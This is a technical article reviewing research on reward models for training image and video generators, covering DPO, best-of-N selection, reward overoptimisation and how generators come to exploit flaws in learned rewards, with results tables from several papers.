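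Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no scores during training, only pairs with a winner and a loser. The pairs can come from people, or from a reward model that scores several images and matches the highest with the lowest. For a diffusion generator, let Δ be the change since the start of training in the error it makes when removing noise from an image. The loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta_{\text{loser}} - \Delta_{\text{winner}})}\right)$$

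The loss falls when the generator improves more on the winner than on the loser. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the generator close to its starting point.

### Why selection finds the reward model's mistakes

Suppose image quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 64 images has an average score of 3.3, but half of that is error, because an image is more likely to come first if the reward model overrates it.

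In this example, quality still rises with N, though more slowly than the score. It can fall if the reward model has a rare but serious blind spot. Suppose the model ranks images perfectly except for the 1% that contain garbled text, which it scores above all others. If people rate those images one standard deviation below average, best-of-N selection gives these results:

| Images per prompt | Chance that at least one has garbled text | Average quality of the selected image |
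|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.71 |

This reward model would be more than 98% accurate on random pairs, but a developer who used it to choose from 256 images would get worse results than one who always took the first image. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each time an image with garbled text scores highest, the generator becomes more likely to produce garbled text again.

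### Overoptimisation before 2025

Research on text models measured this rise and fall in 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they selected the best of N answers with a small model, the true gain followed the curve

$$\text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

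Here d is the square root of a standard measure of how far selection shifts the answers from the generator's usual ones. For best-of-N, that measure is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 3.2 for 64. The constants α and β are fitted to each reward model, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

Larger reward models and more training pairs both led to higher true scores. But the small models overoptimised even though a single consistent judge had supplied all the labels, so correcting human errors would not be enough to prevent overoptimisation.

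In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Kim, Jeong and colleagues showed that image generators overoptimised the reward noticeably when it poorly reflected people's judgements of whether images matched their prompts. Their remedy, TextNorm, compares an image's score for the real prompt with its scores for altered prompts, such as "three red mugs" instead of "two red mugs". An image that is merely attractive scores well for both, so it gains little. When people judged how well images matched their prompts, they preferred those from generators trained with TextNorm about twice as often as those from generators trained on the original rewards.

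Newer reward models have not removed the problem. The paper *HPSv3++* trained FLUX.1 dev on HPSv3's scores for 500 steps. The generator's average HPS v2 score rose throughout, from 0.277 to 0.329. Its GenEval score rose from 0.870 to 0.893 by step 200, then fell to 0.825. GenEval automatically tests whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. With HPSv3++ as the reward, the GenEval score was still 0.903 at step 500. But on the older Stable Diffusion XL, it fell with both rewards, from 0.869 to 0.803 with HPSv3 and to 0.831 with HPSv3++.

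### Equal accuracy, different generators

Reward models that differ only slightly in accuracy can give very different results when used to train a generator. Lian and colleagues trained video reward models with three losses and used each model to train the generator HunyuanVideo with a form of GRPO. The first loss uses ordinary pairs, the second adds ties between passing videos, and the third also trains the reward model to classify each video as pass or fail.

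| Reward model's loss | Accuracy | Average score gap between pass and fail | Human fidelity after training | Motion quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | – | 0.8426 | −0.098 |
| Ordinary pairs | 77.63% | Not listed | 0.8693 | 0.172 |
| With ties | 78.27% | 3.72 | 0.8999 | 0.330 |
| With ties and classification | 78.32% | 2.97 | 0.8826 | 0.115 |

Adding ties raised accuracy by less than a point but more than doubled the gain in human fidelity, which measures whether people in the videos look right. The third model was as accurate as the second, but its generator scored lower on both measures. (Another table in the paper lists the second model's accuracy as 78.48%, which doesn't change the comparison.)

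Lian and colleagues attribute the benefit of ties to how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose a group has one bad video and three good ones. A reward model trained on ordinary pairs might score them 0, 3, 3 and 6, perhaps because the last has a feature that the model overrates. The advantages are then −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training pushes the generator towards only the last video. If training on ties has led the model to score good videos alike, the scores might be 0, 4, 4 and 4. The advantages are then −1.73 for the bad video and 0.58 for each good one, and the generator learns mainly to avoid whatever made the first video bad.

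The paper's explanation for the third model is weaker. It attributes the result to the model's smaller score gap, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking all the scores by a fifth would have no effect. Either the classification loss changed the pattern of scores within groups, or the two training runs differed by chance.

VideoAlign, an older reward model, matched only 54.4% of Lian and colleagues' labels on familiar videos, against 77.6% for their own model trained on ordinary pairs. Surprisingly, training a generator on VideoAlign's motion-quality score gave almost the same human fidelity (0.8695) as training on their model. VideoAlign matched 71.6% of the labels on videos from other generators, which may be closer to what training requires. The accuracy figures may also be for a different VideoAlign score from the one used in training.

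All these results come from automatic metrics, and the motion-quality metric is VideoAlign's own score. Yet the generator trained on that score reached only 0.161 on it, about half the score of the generator trained on Lian and colleagues' reward. Something other than the content of the reward, such as the training settings, probably affected how much each generator improved.

Human ratings of generators don't closely follow reward model accuracy either. In *RewardDance*, the reward model with 4B parameters was four points less accurate than the 2B one on ByteDance's own pairs, but Seedream scored four points higher when trained with the 4B model. Wu, Gao and colleagues suggest that accuracy on unfamiliar data better predicts a generator's ratings. But the 4B and 8B models were equally accurate on such data, and Seedream scored two points higher with the 8B model.

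### Does a wider spread of scores mean better judgement?

*HPSv3++* treats a narrow spread of scores as another warning sign. During reinforcement learning, HPSv3's spread narrowed from 1.07 to 0.82, which the paper interprets as a loss of the ability to tell good images from bad. HPSv3++'s spread grew from 1.23 to 2.67.

However, the researchers also point out that a generator's images become more alike as training proceeds, so HPSv3's narrowing spread may be correct. The widening spread in HPSv3++ is at least partly built in, because one term in its training loss directly rewards a larger spread and the model receives the stage of reinforcement learning as an input. When the researchers kept the images fixed and changed only that input from the first step to the last, the spread for Qwen-Image rose from 0.99 to 1.21, so the increase did not come from the model detecting more in the images.

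Accuracy results give only limited support for using the spread of a reward model's scores to measure its judgement. Training a reward model to narrow its scores lowered its accuracy on HPDv3 from 77.3% to 75.5%, but training it to widen them did not raise accuracy. A collapsed spread can therefore indicate a problem, but a wide spread is little evidence of good judgement. Lian and colleagues' success with ties also suggests that bringing some scores closer together can be useful.

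The best evidence for HPSv3++ as a training reward is a user study. Twelve people compared images from two versions of Qwen-Image for 100 prompts and preferred the version trained on HPSv3++ to the one trained on HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. The two reward models differ in more than their spread, so the study can't show how much the difference in spread contributed. The visual differences were less obvious with gentler training settings, so HPSv3++'s main advantage may be that it withstands more aggressive training.

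Wu, Gao and colleagues also use the spread of rewards to argue that larger reward models are harder to exploit. In their training runs, rewards from the 1B and 2B models soon settled into a narrow range, while those from the 26B model kept varying until late in training. They conclude that the generator trained with the 26B model had not collapsed into making one kind of high-scoring image.

Another possible explanation is that their reward is the probability of a "yes", which can't exceed 1. If a small reward model gives nearly every image a probability of 0.98, the rewards will hardly vary, whether the images are alike or very different. A stricter model's rewards have more room to vary. To test for exploitation, the researchers would have to ask people to rate the images at several points in training and see whether the ratings fall while the reward rises.

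Human ratings of the final generators generally improved with reward model size, which is stronger evidence for larger reward models than the spread is. The ratings also agree with the 2022 results for text. Greater capacity therefore seems to make a reward more useful, although nobody has shown that a 26B model is immune to exploitation.

### Five million votes were not enough

The largest preference dataset to date provides a stronger test. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a website where users choose between images without knowing which generators made them. The votes cover more than 100 generators and run from April 2025 to June 2026. The reward model is built on Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The paper compares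 it with PickScore, which was trained on about 584,000 pairs and has a backbone of about one billion parameters.

They used both rewards to train FLUX.2 dev, then had two AI judges compare its images with the original model's on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained version won.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash: Arena model | Gemini 3.5 Flash: PickScore | GPT-5.4: Arena model | GPT-5.4: PickScore |
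|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| With a checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| With a check for unwanted additions too | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| With a penalty for exploitation too | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

Gemini preferred the Arena reward's results in every row, while GPT-5.4 preferred PickScore's in four of five. Sampling error doesn't explain this conflict, because in the third row the judges preferred opposite rewards and the two rewards' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap under either judge. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, both judges preferred the Arena reward when it was combined with the checks. Nearly nine times as many labels and a far larger backbone therefore did not bring a clear gain on both generators.

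More votes did make the Arena model a better reward for training. Ban and colleagues saved copies of the model during its training and used each to train FLUX.2 dev with the same recipe. With Gemini as the judge, the resulting generators' win rates were 53.7% for the copy trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% for 100,000, 61.1% for 500,000 and 64.2% for all 5.6 million. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes added seven points, while the 56-fold increase from there to the full set added only half as much. Each result comes from a single run, has an uncertainty of about 2.5 points and was scored by Gemini, which favours the Arena reward.

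Neither preference reward worked well alone. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the judged quality levelled off and then fell. The generators left out more and more of the requested content. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the single score, in which better appearance can make up for a missing object.

Their remedy adds a second reward based on a checklist. A language model turns each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains skulls and whether the skulls are tiny. A vision-language model answers them for each image, and the share of "yes" answers is the second reward. A generator trained on the checklist alone won only 36.6% of comparisons, because its images lost detail and style. The two rewards work better together because each penalizes flaws that the other does not.

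Qwen3.6-27B, the backbone of the Arena reward model, also answers the checklist, so it can detect many missing objects when asked directly. Lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why the preference reward fails to penalise them. Either voters gave missing objects too little weight, or too few pairs differed mainly in this way. Su and colleagues found that smaller models similarly lost some of their ability to check captions as they learned people's preferences.

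With the checklist as its reward, the generator learned to add extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. Ban and colleagues added questions about unwanted content, but only for the 31% of prompts that a language model classified as strict. Applying these questions to every prompt lowered the win rate under Gemini from 64.2% to 60.5%, because the generator also removed harmless background detail.

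Finally, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits: garbled text that nobody had requested, and a drift towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style. A detector now checks for both. If it finds either one, the image loses any positive preference reward, so 1.5 becomes 0 and −0.5 stays the same. When the researchers instead added a bonus for passing the detector, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6%, presumably because the bonus gave the generator another target to exploit.

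The penalty didn't raise the generator's overall win rate. The generator won more comparisons for following the prompt and rendering text cleanly, but fewer for style. Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the penalty gave the best result under both judges.

In live votes on Arena, the new version of FLUX.2 dev scored 1202 points and the original scored 1133, which corresponds to the new version winning about 60% of comparisons between them. Ideogram 4 gained 20 points, which corresponds to winning about 53%. This is good evidence that people prefer the new versions, but the votes come from the same website as the training data, and Ban and colleagues work for the company that runs it. They also don't report a live comparison between the Arena reward and PickScore, which could have settled the disagreement between the AI judges.

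### When a reward model supplies the labels

Human votes are expensive, so developers often use a reward model to pick the winners and losers for DPO. The reward model is most likely to have overrated the images it picks as winners and underrated those it picks as losers. Any bias in the reward model causes consistent errors in the new labels.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, compared nine reward models as labellers for inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of an image. They trained two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. These are some of the results on one benchmark, BrushBench:

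| Source of the labels | GPT-4's rating of BrushNet | GPT-4's rating of FLUX.1 Fill | HPS v2's score for BrushNet | PickScore's score for BrushNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 79.4 | 83.9 | 27.51 | 22.13 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 83.5 | 27.50 | 22.13 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 | 27.32 | 22.25 |
| HPS v2 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 27.82 | 22.14 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 27.76 | 22.18 |
| Several models combined | 82.2 | 84.6 | 27.80 | 22.23 |

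HPS v2 favours bright, vivid images with intricate compositions, and PickScore favours the opposite. Training BrushNet on PickScore's labels lowered its HPS v2 score. Yuan and colleagues found that a reward model's labels worked best when its bias offset the generator's. PickScore's labels worked better for BrushNet, whose images are already vivid, and HPS v2's worked better for FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are plainer.

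Accuracy is again a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a generator. HPSv3 predicts human choices better than PickScore on every preference test that Ma and colleagues used, including Pick-a-Pic's. But GPT-4 rated BrushNet two points lower when BrushNet was trained on HPSv3's labels than when it was trained on PickScore's.

Combining reward models helps if their biases differ. The brightness biases of HPS v2 and PickScore can partly cancel, but HPSv3 partly shares HPS v2's bias. Training BrushNet on HPSv3's labels raised its HPS v2 score by four-fifths as much as training on HPS v2's own labels did, perhaps because both reward models learned from HPDv2. Yuan and colleagues report that they had to recalibrate their original combination of reward models because generators could still exploit it.

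### Photographs instead of labelled pairs

A correct label can also train a generator to produce flawed images if both images in the pair are poor. A reward model can usefully learn that a hand with six fingers is better than one with eight, but a generator trained with DPO on that pair learns to make the six-fingered hand more likely.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, therefore used professional photographs as the winners. To make each loser, they used an old inpainting model to redraw the most noticeable part of the photograph, which usually made it worse. They first trained generators to make images that were harder to distinguish from the photographs, then trained them with DPO on the pairs. The table shows automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022. DeQA measures technical image quality.

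| Training data and method | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| 851,000 human-labelled pairs, DPO | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| 512 photograph pairs, DPO only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| 512 photograph pairs, both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Images from Pick-a-Pic v2, both stages | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Popular AI images from the website Civitai, both stages | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

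With both stages, 512 photographs matched or beat 851,000 labelled pairs on every measure. When a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, was trained the same way, participants in a user study with 18 people and 60 prompts preferred it to the baselines.

But much of the gain comes from the first stage, which the generator trained on labelled pairs did not have. With DPO alone, the generator trained on photographs scored lower than the one trained on labelled pairs on PickScore, HPSv3 and an aesthetics score, and higher only on DeQA. The images don't have to be photographs, since training on popular AI-generated ones gave higher scores on all three measures in the table.

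Human preferences also enter this method in other ways. Chen and colleagues took their photographs from HPDv3, where they had already been selected for aesthetic quality, and kept the 512 with the highest PickScores. Civitai's most popular images reflect its users' votes. HPSv3 was also trained on photographs from HPDv3, so its high scores for the new generators may partly reflect this shared source. The method doesn't require people to label each pair, but it still depends on people having chosen good images.
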